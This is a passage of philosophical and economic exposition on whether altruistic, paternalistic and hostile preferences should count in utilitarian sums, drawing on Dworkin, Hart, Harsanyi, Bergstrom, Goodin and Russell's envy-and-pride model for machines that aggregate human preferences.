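So far we have used the weights only to add up utilities in a given outcome. Ray and Vohra ask what outcome people reach when each chooses for herself. In the games they study, a player's utility depends on her own action and on the other players' utilities, so the others' actions affect her only through how satisfied they are. They prove that every equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal. If no player can do better by changing only her own action, then even changing everyone's actions together could not make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

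The theorem has three conditions. First, for every set of actions, the utilities must have a single solution and must not grow without limit. This is a more general form of the requirement that echoes die out. Second, if we fix some players' utilities, the same must hold for the rest. Third, each player's utility must change without jumps as the others' utilities change.

The result is easy to see for people who wish each other well. If Lena's personal utility depends only on what she does, and Tom's only on what he does, each can do what is best for themselves. That also does the most for anyone who cares about them, so one outcome is best for everybody. The theorem is more surprising because it also covers envy, hatred and any mixture of these with love. Ray and Vohra give an informal explanation, which they stress is not a proof. When a player has already chosen her best action, changing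 it slightly makes almost no difference to her own utility, so it has almost no effect through her on people who love or hate her.

The theorem fails for paternalistic preferences, because they are about what another person does. Suppose Lena's mother wants her to stay an accountant, and Lena wants her mother to stop smoking. Each gains 1 unit by doing as she likes and makes the other lose 5. If both do as they like, each ends up 4 units worse off than if both had given way, but either would lose 1 unit by giving way alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all chosen differently. Ray and Vohra show that one can still write such a game as if the players cared only about each other's utilities, but the utilities then either change discontinuously or violate one of the other two conditions.

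The theorem also doesn't apply when people have to divide something. The house Lena and Tom inherited affects both of them directly, however they feel about each other. Ray and Vohra point out that when benevolent people trade in a market, the result is generally not Pareto optimal, since they may want others to have more wealth than the market gives them. They don't claim that the kind of game they study is common. People in the nicotine-patch and payment experiments readily overrode what others wanted, so there are probably many real conflicts within families that the theorem doesn't cover.

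### Altruism without a common scale

All these calculations assume that we have put everyone's utilities on a common scale. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, point out how much depends on this assumption. Suppose Lena prefers the bakery to accountancy, while her mother thinks accountancy is 1 unit better and adds Lena's utility to her own view. If we say that Lena loses 0.5 units by staying an accountant, her mother wants her to stay, but if we say that she loses 2, her mother wants her to go. Both numbers fit Lena's ranking, so her ranking and her mother's formula don't determine what her mother wants.

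They therefore define altruism without utilities. They describe a parent by a rule that takes any preferences her child might have and gives the preferences she acts on. One parent is more altruistic than another if the child would rather have the first parent's choices, whatever the child prefers and whatever options are available. Their first theorem shows that this is equivalent to a simpler condition: whenever the less altruistic parent shares the child's preference for one option over another, the more altruistic parent shares it too.

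They judge whether a parent is altruistic at all by her core preferences, the ones she follows when the child doesn't mind either way. She counts as altruistic if she is at least as altruistic, in the same sense, as someone who always follows those preferences. Their second theorem proves that this is the same as obeying the Pareto principle, which here means that she acts on her core preferences whenever the child's preferences agree with them.

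This standard is very easy to meet. A parent who always follows her own core preferences meets it, because she does what the child wants whenever she happens to want it too. The standard also puts selfish and paternalistic parents in the same class, since neither adjusts to what the child wants. If the child could have any preferences at all, then when two parents in that class have different core preferences, neither would count as more altruistic than the other, because some children would prefer the first parent's choices and others the second's.

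Without a scale, the definition also can't measure how much more altruistic one person is than another, so it can't replace the 0.1 and 0.2 in the siblings' equations. Dziewulski and Woźny consider only a parent whose choices affect a child, and leave cases where two people affect each other for later work.

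## Should altruistic preferences count in the total?

Suppose a town council has one shop to let, and two bakers want it. Lena has ten friends in the town, who each give her personal utility a caring weight of 0.1. Omar has just moved there, and nobody knows him. Either baker would gain 8 units of personal utility from the shop. If the council adds up personal utilities, the two bakers tie. If it adds up total utilities, letting the shop to Lena is worth 16 and letting it to Omar is worth 8, so Omar would have to gain more than twice as much personal utility as Lena to get it.

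### Dworkin and Hart on double counting

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin argued that utilitarianism owes much of its appeal to treating everyone's wishes equally. But if the total includes external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, a person's chance of getting what he wants depends partly on how much others like him or approve of the way he lives. Dworkin thought this was unfair to people who are less liked or approved of. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, quotes Dworkin's description of counting external preferences as "a form of double counting".

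The objection to counting external preferences applies to goodwill as well as contempt. One of Dworkin's examples is a law school that excludes black students. A white applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Chang adds the example of a white man who despises nobody and is pleased when black people succeed, but is even more pleased when white people do. If his preferences count, black applicants can lose their places because of his goodwill, just as they would because of contempt.

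Counting a gain several times is unfair only when uneven affection makes some people's gains count more times than others'. If everyone in the town gave everyone else the same caring weight, the council would count every gain the same number of times and rank the options just as it would by adding up personal utilities. But affection is very uneven. The Harvard students favoured their friends even in secret, and adding up total utilities that include such preferences would give more weight to people with many friends.

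The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart denied that anyone's preference gets counted twice. In *Between Utility and Rights* (1979, reprinted in Nino's *Rights*, 1992), he discusses Dworkin's example of a man who wants a swimming pool for his own use and has the support of a neighbour who doesn't swim. Each has one preference, and the sum counts each preference once. Real double counting would mean giving a Brahmin's preference twice the weight of an Untouchable's. Hart argued that ignoring the neighbour would be "undercounting", and presumably just as bad. The legal scholar Edwin Baker had made a similar complaint about "half counting" a year earlier.

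Hart also considered the 1967 reform of England's laws against homosexuality. He thought that heterosexuals who wanted this freedom for others may well have decided the outcome against heterosexuals who wanted to deny it. If so, he asked how the losing side could complain that the procedure had failed to treat them as equals. People may lose a vote only because too few others agree with them, not because others think less of them.

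Dworkin and Hart count different things. Hart counts preferences, and each of Lena's friends has only one preference about the shop. Dworkin's complaint makes more sense if we count gains, because Lena's gain of 8 units appears in eleven people's utilities. His complaint therefore fits a total meant to measure welfare, while Hart's fits one meant to give people a say.

In *A Matter of Principle* (1985), Dworkin replied that he had meant the phrase about double counting "to summarize the argument, not to make it". As Chang presents it, the argument is that some external preferences conflict with the reason for adding up preferences. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight. A Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because of who they are. A utilitarian has to regard the theory behind that preference as false, so she can't treat the preference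 as one more taste to satisfy.

This argument is much weaker against kind preferences. Lena's friends simply like her and have no theory about whose wishes matter. Chang would leave out their wishes anyway, because someone with equal concern for everybody would give no weight to a wish that favours some people over others. Leaving them out would satisfy Omar, but Chang's reason does not apply to the wishes of someone who cares about all other people equally. Hart had also pointed out that if the problem is contempt, the content of a preference matters, not whether it is about other people. One could then exclude only hostile preferences, as Harsanyi did before he accepted Dworkin's view.

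Dworkin didn't expect officials to separate personal from external preferences in a real election, since a ballot doesn't show the voter's reasons. He wanted legal rights to protect the liberties that external preferences were most likely to threaten. Hart found it paradoxical that, on this view, people would have fewer rights as their society became more tolerant, because there would be fewer prejudices to protect them from.

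### Generous choices about one's own life

Leaving out preferences about others (external preferences) can exclude too much, because these preferences also affect how people want to live themselves. Dworkin considered someone who wants less of a good so that others can have more. He thought we may have to ignore this wish too, since it depends on an external preference. Chang objects that a planner who ignored it would see the person's self-denial as a mistake to correct. The planner would also have a reason to make environmentalists recycle less, because the total would include the effort they put in but not the satisfaction they get.

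Chang cites a similar example from the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. An opera singer wouldn't perform for the fee alone, but she also enjoys pleasing an audience, so she performs. If that enjoyment doesn't count, the planner should stop her from singing.

Chang's solution is to count a moral or generous preference when it concerns the person's own life and ignore it when it concerns other people's lives. This lets the singer sing, but it has the odd result of counting the wish of a neighbour who helps Lena because helping feels good, while ignoring the wish of one who simply wants her to have an oven. That would be perverse if the sum were supposed to reward kindness, but it makes more sense if the sum measures how well each person's own life is going.

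### Gandhi and Bundy

Critics of adding up preferences already complain that it gives Mahatma Gandhi's preferences no more weight than those of the serial killer Ted Bundy. Leaving out preferences about others seems to make this worse. It would exclude many of Gandhi's preferences, including the ones people most admire, but none of Bundy's if we assume that he cared only about himself.

An exchange in an online discussion suggests that Gandhi may nevertheless prefer to have his altruism left out. Suppose he cares about Bundy's personal utility exactly as much as his own, while Bundy cares only about himself:

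U(Gandhi) = v(Gandhi) + v(Bundy) and U(Bundy) = v(Bundy).

Adding these total utilities gives v(Gandhi) + 2v(Bundy), so Bundy's personal utility has twice the weight of Gandhi's, although Gandhi wanted them to have equal weight. Adding only the personal utilities gives v(Gandhi) + v(Bundy), which equals Gandhi's total utility, so someone who maximised this sum would do exactly what Gandhi wants.

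Normalising the utilities can increase Bundy's advantage. Suppose that each man's personal utility runs from 0 to 1, and that the same outcomes are best and worst for both. Gandhi's total utility then runs from 0 to 2, so range normalisation halves it and leaves Bundy's unchanged. The sum becomes 0.5v(Gandhi) + 1.5v(Bundy), which gives Bundy's personal utility three times the weight of Gandhi's.

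| What we add up | Weight of Gandhi's personal utility | Weight of Bundy's personal utility |
|---|---|---|
| Personal utilities | 1 | 1 |
| Total utilities | 1 | 2 |
| Total utilities, each scaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose there is one blanket, which would give Gandhi 0.5 units of personal utility or Bundy 0.3. Gandhi thinks he should have it, since he would get more out of it. Maximizing the sum of personal utilities would also give it to him. But the sum of total utilities is 0.5 if Gandhi gets the blanket and 0.6 if Bundy does, so maximizing that sum would give it to Bundy.

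The result also holds for milder altruists. If Gandhi gives Bundy's personal utility a weight of 0.4, he wants it to count 0.4 times as much as his own. The sum of personal utilities counts the two equally, which already gives Bundy more weight than Gandhi wants, and the sum of total utilities counts Bundy's 1.4 times as much. As long as these two are the only people involved and Gandhi's weight for Bundy is between 0 and 1, including his altruism in the sum never makes him better off, even by his own total utility.

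However, this assumes that Gandhi wants for Bundy what Bundy wants for himself. Gandhi might instead want Bundy to achieve spiritual salvation, which doesn't interest Bundy. Suppose a month at a retreat would lower Bundy's personal utility by 0.2 units and wouldn't affect Gandhi's own life, but would raise Gandhi's total utility by 0.5 units because he thinks it would do Bundy good. If Bundy goes, the sum of personal utilities falls by 0.2, but the sum of total utilities rises by 0.3. In this case, Gandhi does better if the sum includes his preferences about Bundy.

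So we can tell benevolent altruists, but not paternalistic ones, that leaving their altruistic preferences out of the total often gives them more of what they want. Gandhi is now in the same position as Lena's mother. Whether he loses anything he was entitled to depends on whether he should have had a say in Bundy's spiritual life.

The people in the exchange also meant different things by a selfish preference. One meant any preference a person had before he started giving weight to other people's utilities. If Gandhi had always wanted Bundy to be saved, that wish would count. Another meant wanting something for oneself, such as a cheeseburger, rather than wanting hungry people to have food. Under this definition, which is closer to personal utility, Gandhi's wish would never count. The first definition is hard to apply, since few people could say which of their wishes came first.

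### Should the rule avoid penalising altruists?

As with Gandhi, the sum of total utilities gives less weight to the life of Primus, the most generous of the five siblings in Demski's example, than to each of his siblings' lives. Demski thinks this is unfair. He sees utilitarianism as a coalition of people who agree to take on each other's interests, and he wants its rules to be fair to those who do so early.

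Suppose two people form such a coalition by averaging their utility functions. If both are selfish, each person's life gets half the weight. But if the first person has already replaced his utility function with an average of both, averaging again gives his life a quarter of the weight and the other person's three quarters. This is the same ratio as in Gandhi's case after normalisation, and the second person did nothing to earn the extra weight.

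One of Demski's readers thought altruists should get a smaller share. The reader argued that if we want to satisfy the group's preferences as far as possible, we should worry less about Primus, because he is already partly satisfied when his siblings do well. The reader agreed that this could encourage people to care less about others, but thought we should deal with that when we choose how to act, not by changing how we represent what people want.

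The blanket example shows a weakness in this argument. When Bundy gets the blanket, Gandhi gains 0.3 units of total utility because he cares about Bundy, but he would have gained 0.5 by having it himself, so his altruism makes up for only part of his loss. The sum favours Bundy only because it counts Bundy's 0.3 units again as a gain to Gandhi. The argument therefore works only if we accept that this is a second gain, which is what Dworkin and Hart disagreed about.

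A more practical problem is that adding up total utilities gives people an incentive to care less about others, or to pretend to. If Gandhi tells us that he is selfish, the sum we calculate is v(Gandhi) + v(Bundy), which is exactly what he wants. An honest altruist gets a worse outcome by his own unselfish standards than one who lies. If we add up personal utilities instead, Gandhi has no reason to lie about how much he cares. A paternalist might still present his wishes for others as wishes about his own life, like the exiled parent who wants to be someone whose children do well.

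Demski often thinks in terms of a rule for individuals, which is to give each person the caring weight that she gives you, plus a little more. If Primus followed this rule, he would lower his weight for each sibling from 0.2 to just over 0.1. His disadvantage would almost disappear, but only because he had become less generous. Adding up only personal utilities would give all five siblings equal weight without any of them having to change.

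Incentives matter less if we don't have to rely on what people say. The reader was thinking of something like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would use the preferences people would have on reflection. Someone who had adopted other people's interests as a strategy would have mostly the same extrapolated preferences as before, so it wouldn't matter much when he joined the coalition. People who intrinsically care about others would still get a smaller share. The reader was happy to reward people for choosing to care as part of a bargain, but saw no reason to reward those who simply care.

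### Altruism in cost-benefit analysis

Economists face a similar question when they advise governments on whether a public project is worth its cost. They often ask people how much they would pay for it, then compare the total with the cost. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) describes a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, people there said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone. Many projects could therefore pass or fail depending on whether we count altruism.

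Suppose Lena and Tom live in two halves of a house with old wiring. Replacing it would cost each of them $70, and each values their own added safety at $60. Each also cares half as much about the other's net gain as about their own. An analyst who includes their altruistic benefits counts $60 for each person's own safety and $30 for the other's. The total benefit is then $180 and the total cost is $140, so she recommends new wiring.

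But if Lena cares about Tom's net gain, she also minds that he has to pay. Each of them loses their own $10 plus half of the other's $10 loss, which makes $15 each and $30 between them.

| What the analyst counts | Benefits | Costs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what each person gains and pays | $120 | $140 | −$20 |
| Altruistic concern for benefits but not for costs | $180 | $140 | +$40 |
| Altruistic concern for both | $180 | $210 | −$30 |

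Altruism increases both the benefits and the costs by half, so it can't turn this loss into a gain, and the analyst would have reached the right conclusion by ignoring it.

The economist Paul Milgrom argued in 1993 that cost-benefit studies should add up only private values, the amounts people would pay for benefits to themselves. Bergstrom had argued the same for altruism that respects what others want. According to Bergstrom, Michael Hanemann objected that values held for altruistic reasons are as legitimate as any others. He may be right, but that doesn't justify the analyst's $180, because Lena's concern about Tom's bill is as legitimate as her concern about his safety.

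Analysts can make this mistake by asking the wrong question. Bergstrom imagines a couple, Alice and Bob, who could rent a larger flat with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. If an analyst asks each of them how much extra rent they would pay for the flat, both will say $150, and the analyst will think it is worth up to $300 in extra rent. If the analyst instead asks how much each would pay if they split the extra rent equally, both will say $100. At any extra rent above $200, an equal split makes both of them worse off.

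For larger groups, Bergstrom proves that if the private values of a project add up to more than its cost, some way of sharing the cost leaves everyone better off. The main condition, stated in the published version (Bergstrom 2006), is that people's concern for others must respect what those others themselves prefer.

The converse isn't true, because everybody can want a project whose private values add up to less than its cost. In private values, the stranger's operation cost the ten friends 1 unit each and gave the patient only 8, but all eleven people wanted it.

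Bergstrom points out that when people would be glad to give money away, even a wasteful project can look good to all of them. Suppose a unit of personal utility is worth the same amount of money to each of the friends and the patient. If the friends gave the patient the money directly, he would gain 10 units instead of the 8 he gets from the operation. Each friend's total utility would rise by −1 + 0.2 × 10 = 1, compared with 0.6 for the operation. Everyone would prefer the gift, so the operation looked good only compared with doing nothing.

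The example also depends on the friends not caring about one another. If each friend gave the other nine the same weight of 0.2 that he gives the patient, paying would change his total utility by −1 + 0.2 × (8 − 9) = −1.2, and he would vote against it.

Bergstrom sets aside cases like the operation by considering a society where no transfer of money alone would please everyone. Under some standard assumptions about preferences and costs, spending more on a public good can benefit everybody there only if the private values of a small increase add up to at least its cost. So we can use private values to tell whether to spend more or less. They don't settle every large project, because some can fail the test and still leave everyone better off.

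### When the concern is paternalistic

So far, Lena has wanted Tom to have what he would choose for himself. Suppose she instead cares about his safety but not about his money, and he feels the same way about her. She counts half of his $60 benefit and none of his $70 cost, so her total utility changes by −$10 + $30 = $20, and so does his. Both now want the new wiring. If we are adding up total utilities, the analyst's comparison of $180 with $140 gives the right answer in this case.

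The economist Michael Jones-Lee studied this kind of "safety-focussed" concern. Bergstrom reports that he found the right measure of benefits lies between the private values and the values that include altruism. For Lena and Tom, the measure depends on how much weight they give to each other's money. The table shows the highest price per person at which neither of them would object to the new wiring.

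| Weight for the other's safety | Weight for the other's money | Highest acceptable price per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $72 |
| 0.5 | 0 | $90 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | $50 |

In the first row, they accept the same price as two selfish people would. In the last row, each thinks the other worries too much about safety, so they would refuse new wiring at $55 even though it is worth $60 to each of them. Paternalistic concern changes the highest price they will accept when each trades the other's safety against money at a different rate than the other would. It changes the verdict if the actual price lies between the limit for selfish people and the new limit.

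It is hard to tell from surveys which kind of concern people have. The people in Greensboro would pay about five times as much to reduce the hazard for all of North Carolina as for themselves, and about six times as much to reduce it for the whole United States. If they gave every stranger the same caring weight, they should have been willing to pay far more for the whole country than for the state. Some may have stated what they thought was a decent contribution. In another study that Bergstrom describes, researchers asked people why they would pay to restore animal populations. About 40% said they wanted to do their fair share, and others said they would enjoy having contributed to a good cause.

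Economists can avoid some of these problems by studying what people pay for their own safety, for instance when they buy a safer car or accept lower wages for a less dangerous job. This method doesn't work for something like the survival of the whooping crane, which people may value even if they never expect to see one.

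## Should hostile preferences count in the total?

Lena's ten friends made her gains count for more when the council added up total utilities. Enemies have the opposite effect, even if their hostility is mild. Suppose Nora is the town's traffic warden, and 100 people she has fined each give her personal utility a caring weight of −0.02. Each would give up about two cents to make her lose a dollar, and most would probably deny being hostile. Her personal utility counts once in her own total utility and −0.02 times in each of theirs, so its weight in the sum is 1 − 100 × 0.02 = −1.

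If the council cancels Nora's holiday, she loses 8 units of personal utility and her critics gain 0.16 units each, or 16 altogether, so the sum rises by 8. Each further harm of the same size would raise it by another 8, without limit. A council that maximised this sum would even make other people in the town worse off, by up to 8 units in total, to spoil her holiday.

One could try to soften the result by giving hostility less weight. Chang rejects this for racial hatred, because the harm would still be justified if there were enough haters for each victim. The table shows the weight of Nora's personal utility in the sum if we count her critics' dislike in full or at a tenth of its strength.

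| Number of critics | Counted in full | Counted at a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 100 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 500 | −9 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −19 | −1 |

With the discount, it takes ten times as many critics to turn the sum against her. That might be enough to protect her in a small town, but not in a country, which could have that many critics.

### Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill

Harsanyi wanted to exclude all hostile preferences from the total. In his 1977 essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice even when the preferences are informed. If one of Nora's critics would still want to hurt her after reflection, his wish doesn't count.

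Harsanyi excludes hostile preferences because he thinks our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards the man who lost his lawsuit to Lena gives us a reason to help him find a job or a decent lawyer, but it can't oblige us to help him hurt Lena out of malice. He remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", so only his hostile preferences are left out of the total.

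According to the same essay, a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for him, which seems to conflict with ignoring some of them. The two views are compatible if his hostile wants count toward what is good for him but not toward what other people owe him. Perhaps the bakery's failure would be good for the man, but nobody has a duty to bring it about.

Harsanyi's other argument for adding up utilities is harder to reconcile with the exclusion. He asked which society someone would choose if she had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position, with that person's tastes. In a town of only Nora and her critics, the chooser would have 100 chances in 101 of being a critic. Her expected utility would rise by (100 × 0.02 − 1)/101, or about 0.01, for each unit that Nora lost, so she would choose to have Nora harmed. The philosopher Eric Rakowski held that utilitarians abandon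 their motivating idea if they leave out external preferences. Chang replies that this is true if the idea is self-interested choice under ignorance, but not if it is equal concern for everyone. Harsanyi used both ideas, but only equal concern supports his exclusion.

Harsanyi also admitted that he had no general test for which interests to exclude. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear criterion, and Harsanyi thought finding one would be a major step forward.

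His argument is weaker against the pleasure people take in someone's misfortune. Such pleasure is part of their own lives, so it belongs to personal utility, like the neighbour's sleepless nights over Lena's oven. If Nora's critics each got 0.02 units of pleasure for every unit she lost, her weight would be −1 even in the sum of personal utilities. Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore "non-affective" altruism and malice, meaning concern for others that doesn't change one's own happiness. The critics' pleasure would still count, because it is part of their own happiness.

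The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought hostile pleasure should stay in the total. He held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadism repels us because real sadists do harm. He imagined a universe with only one inhabitant, who enjoys the false belief that others are being tortured, and thought it better for this person to be happy than unhappy. Goodwill toward others doesn't obviously give us a reason to disagree, since nobody gets hurt. To keep the critics' enjoyment from counting against Nora, Harsanyi would also need to claim that a pleasure has no weight when it comes from somebody's real suffering. Many people would accept this claim, but it differs from saying that we have no duty to help the malicious.

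### Counting hostility and outweighing it

Other utilitarians would count hostile satisfactions but expect the victims' suffering to outweigh them. In a case from Bernard Williams that Chang discusses, a prejudiced majority strongly dislikes even knowing that a small minority is present. If enough people feel this strongly enough, removing the minority will give a higher total. The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that no real bigots have desires intense enough to outweigh what their victims would suffer. He thought our ordinary principles have to be simple enough to teach and to use under stress, so we shouldn't expect them to fit fantastic cases.

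But the desires don't have to be intense if enough people have them, as Nora's critics show. Chang adds that hostile preferences can also matter in realistic cases. When the other arguments about an immigration rule or a law on sexual conduct are closely balanced, counting xenophobia or homophobia could decide the matter. Other preferences would probably outweigh hostile ones toward a typical stranger, since more people will pay to help strangers than to harm them. This protection is weakest for people whom many others dislike, who need it most.

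Hare also hoped that people would give up harmful desires if institutions discouraged them. Kaplow and Shavell, who gave the opera singer example, made a similar suggestion. Chang objects that persecution would then be wrong only because the persecutors can change. We would still oppose it if we learned that they couldn't.

Kaplow and Shavell's main argument, developed at length in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), is that anyone who judges outcomes by something besides people's utilities must sometimes make everybody worse off. This doesn't depend on how the numbers turn out. An example of Sen's shows how the argument works. In one situation, the state taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In the other, the poor person is allowed to torture the rich one and enjoys it. Each person's utility is the same in both situations, but most people think the torture is worse. If both people were made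 very slightly better off in the torture case, they would both prefer it to the tax. We would still choose the tax and overrule them both, unless our objection to torture were so weak that a tiny gain in utility cancelled it.

Chang answers that a theory can contain several principles and give unanimity priority over the rest. On his view, the source of a satisfaction matters only when people disagree. If the rich person would rather be tortured than taxed, she can waive her protection. The drawback of this solution is that the ranking jumps suddenly, because the torturer's pleasure counts if his victim slightly prefers the torture but not if she slightly prefers the tax.

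But people can also unanimously want something out of hostility. Suppose 100 people dislike one another as mildly as Nora's critics dislike her, and a flood would cost each of them 1 unit of personal utility. Each would also gain 99 × 0.02 = 1.98 units from the others' losses, so all 100 would vote for the flood. Chang's rule would allow it, and Harsanyi's wouldn't. Kaplow and Shavell could object that stopping the flood makes everyone worse off, but this is true only if satisfying someone's dislikes is good for her. If each person's good depends only on her own life, the flood makes everyone worse off. In this case, Harsanyi's rule seems better.

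### Laundering preferences

Many people respond to perverse preferences by adding rights. They include every preference in the sum, then forbid certain outcomes however high they score. In *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, Goodin (1995) calls this retreat from utility to rights premature. He argues that we should first see whether we can clean up the preferences themselves.

Goodin thinks people turn to rights because their idea of a preference is too narrow. Economists usually record only how someone ranks the options, but she also has reasons for her ranking, and information about those reasons is still information about what she wants. We can therefore use what Goodin, as quoted by Chang, calls "input filters" to keep certain kinds of preference out of the sum, and still hold that social choices should satisfy people's wants. Goodin tries to justify these filters from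 the decision procedure itself, arguing that when we choose to add up preferences, we commit ourselves to some view about which ones can count. This resembles Dworkin's argument about the Nazi.

Nora's case shows why a filter is useful even when people have rights. A right to fair treatment at work might stop the council from sacking her, but the council also decides which street to dig up first and where to put a noisy generator. No list of rights covers every such choice, and a sum that gives her a negative weight would be biased against her in all of them. A filter prevents this by removing hostile preferences before everyone's utilities are added up.

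A court can enforce a right without knowing why anyone wanted to break it, but filtering out hostile preferences requires someone to sort preferences by motive, which economists find difficult even in experiments designed for that purpose. A cautious designer would probably use both rights and a filter.

### Envy and pride in Russell's model

Russell treats hostile preferences as a problem for the design of machines. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) uses three coefficients to describe how one person feels about another: c for caring, e for envy and p for pride. If v₁ is her own personal utility and v₂ is the other person's, her total utility is

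U₁ = v₁ + cv₂ − e(v₂ − v₁) + p(v₁ − v₂).

Collecting the terms gives

U₁ = (1 + e + p)v₁ + (c − e − p)v₂.

A sadist has a negative c. But someone with a positive c can also prefer that the other person have less, if her envy and pride together exceed her caring. For example, if c = 0.1, e = 0.2 and p = 0.1, she gives the other person a weight of 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.2.

In slides for a 2019 talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell recommends that machines "zero out negative-altruism preferences", and lists sadism, pride and envy as examples. For sadism, he can rely on Harsanyi's argument about goodwill. Envy and pride raise the further problem of positional goods, which people value because others don't have them. For example, a machine couldn't help everyone get the biggest house in the street, though it could help them all get a warmer house.

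Ignoring these preferences is hard to reconcile with Russell's first principle, that the machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences. A machine that leaves out envy also follows its designers' view of which preferences deserve to be realised. He could reply that any machine serving many people needs some rule for combining their preferences, even if the rule is to count them all.

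Under the formula, envy cancels out of the sum if everybody envies everybody else equally, because each person's gain from being ahead is another's loss from being behind. A machine that maximised the sum of total utilities would then act as if nobody were envious. But if envy is uneven, it doesn't cancel, and more envious people get more weight. For example, if one of two people has an envy coefficient of 0.3 and neither has any other feelings about the other, the sum is 1.3v₁ + 0.7v₂. The envious person gets almost twice the weight of the other, much as Bundy did better than Gandhi. The case for leaving out envy is therefore strongest when some people are more envious than others, as they surely are.

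It is less clear how a machine could do this. Suppose someone has c = 0.3 and e = 0.3, so his caring and envy cancel out and he acts as if indifferent to the other person. If the machine removes his envy, it will treat him as an altruist with a caring weight of 0.3. If it removes only negative totals, it will treat him as selfish. His choices between outcomes for the two of them can't show which description is right, so the machine would need other evidence about his motives.

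Removing pride would also remove some harmless wishes. If Lena trains for years to win a baking competition, she wants to beat the other bakers, not just bake an excellent cake. A machine that gave her ambition no weight would have little reason to hold the competition. One could count her wish to win and leave out any wish that the losers be miserable, but the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

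### Punishment, unfairness and one's own surroundings

Many people want a murderer to suffer even if his punishment deters nobody. Harsanyi's list seems to exclude this wish as resentment. But someone who thinks the murderer deserves to suffer may bear him no personal ill will, and may want the same for her own brother if he committed murder.

A person who wants a murderer to suffer because he deserves it would serve her own view badly by having her wish counted in the total. If a million fans want a singer's killer to suffer, and hardly anyone notices the murder of a lonely pensioner, the sum will favour punishing the singer's killer more. People who believe in desert think a punishment should fit the crime, so they should object to making it depend on how many people want it. Their belief makes more sense as a claim about justice, which they can defend when citizens debate the law. Their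 fear of being murdered, though, can go into the sum like any other fear.

The claim might still be rejected in that debate. A utilitarian who rejects desert sees no reason to make the murderer suffer for its own sake. Williams suggested that utilitarians could ignore any distress people feel only because of views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. This would exclude the distress of someone who can't bear to see a murderer go unpunished.

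Envy is harder to exclude when it includes a complaint of unfairness. Many definitions of envy, but not all, include a desire that the rival not have the envied thing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose Lena's former classmate wants her to earn less because he thinks she got her accountancy job through a family friend. John Rawls would call this resentment rather than envy, because the classmate thinks her advantage is unjust. Harsanyi's list of preferences to exclude contains both envy and resentment. The poorer participants in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, who mostly burned money that others had received as gifts, may have felt much as the classmate does.

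We could ask whether the classmate would drop his objection if he learned that Lena had won the job fairly. If so, he objects to the unfair appointment, and we can look into that directly. If not, he is probably just envious. But a sum of utilities does not count complaints about fairness separately. The total is the same whether two people get 10 and 0 units of personal utility or 5 each. If we dismiss the poorer person's objection as envy, nothing in the sum favours the equal outcome. So anyone who excludes envy should also consider whether the rule for combining utilities needs a term for how evenly they are spread.

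A hostile wish can also look like a wish about one's own life. Sen and Williams discuss an example in which Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more for Ms B not to read it. They argue that the stronger wish needn't matter more, because only the weaker one concerns his own reading. Mr A could answer that he wants to live in a town where nobody reads such books, and the town is surely part of his life. Chang notes that one can restate any external preference this way if the "goods" a person enjoys include the satisfaction of his wishes about others. He suggests that Dworkin must have meant something narrower by "goods", perhaps only sensory or physical experiences.

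Chang draws the line with the example of pornography. People who don't want to encounter it have a legitimate reason, even if it is a moral one, to restrict its public display, but not to stop others from looking at it in private. By this standard, a neighbour who objects to the noise of Lena's mixers at four in the morning has a personal preference, and the man from the lawsuit, who objects to her success, has an external one.

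We could test such a wish by imagining a different person in the same surroundings. If the man says he objects to the noise, we can ask whether he would object to another baker with the same machines. The test is less useful when the person and the surroundings are hard to separate. Someone who dislikes hearing a foreign language in the street may be hostile to the speakers, or may feel lonely when he can't follow the conversation.

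Some hostile people also suffer. The man may get headaches whenever he passes a full bakery, and a headache is part of his own life by any definition. The economist James Mirrlees, whose view Sen and Williams summarise, proposed ignoring some effects of this kind when the person "could just decide not to be unhappy". Most people can't stop minding so easily. But we can care about the man's headaches without thinking Lena should have to close the bakery to cure them. If he can take another route to work or get help with his anger, we can relieve his distress without satisfying his hostility.

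### An agent who opposes everyone

One of Demski's readers imagined a more extreme case, a "consensus spoiler" who wants the opposite of what everyone else wants and has a caring weight of −1 for each of them. Even if 100 people all prefer a park to a rubbish dump, the park isn't a Pareto improvement, because the spoiler prefers the dump. Demski preferred the example of a spoiler who reverses only one person's preferences, which is enough to rule out every Pareto improvement and doesn't require us to compare different people's utilities first.

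The reader inferred that the group could then recommend nothing and couldn't even oppose a mass murderer who wanted as many deaths as possible. Demski answered that the Pareto condition doesn't stop a group from preferring other changes too, so the group can still oppose the murderer. But the condition then allows everything, including the dump.

Harsanyi's weighted sum shows how this happens. If a spoiler's utility is exactly minus Lena's, their two terms in the sum add up to

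wₗu − wₛu = (wₗ − wₛ)u,

where u is Lena's utility, wₗ is her weight and wₛ is the spoiler's. Both weights must be positive, but their difference can be any number at all. A group that works against Lena therefore meets the condition just as well as one that helps her. If the weights are equal, her preferences disappear from the sum.

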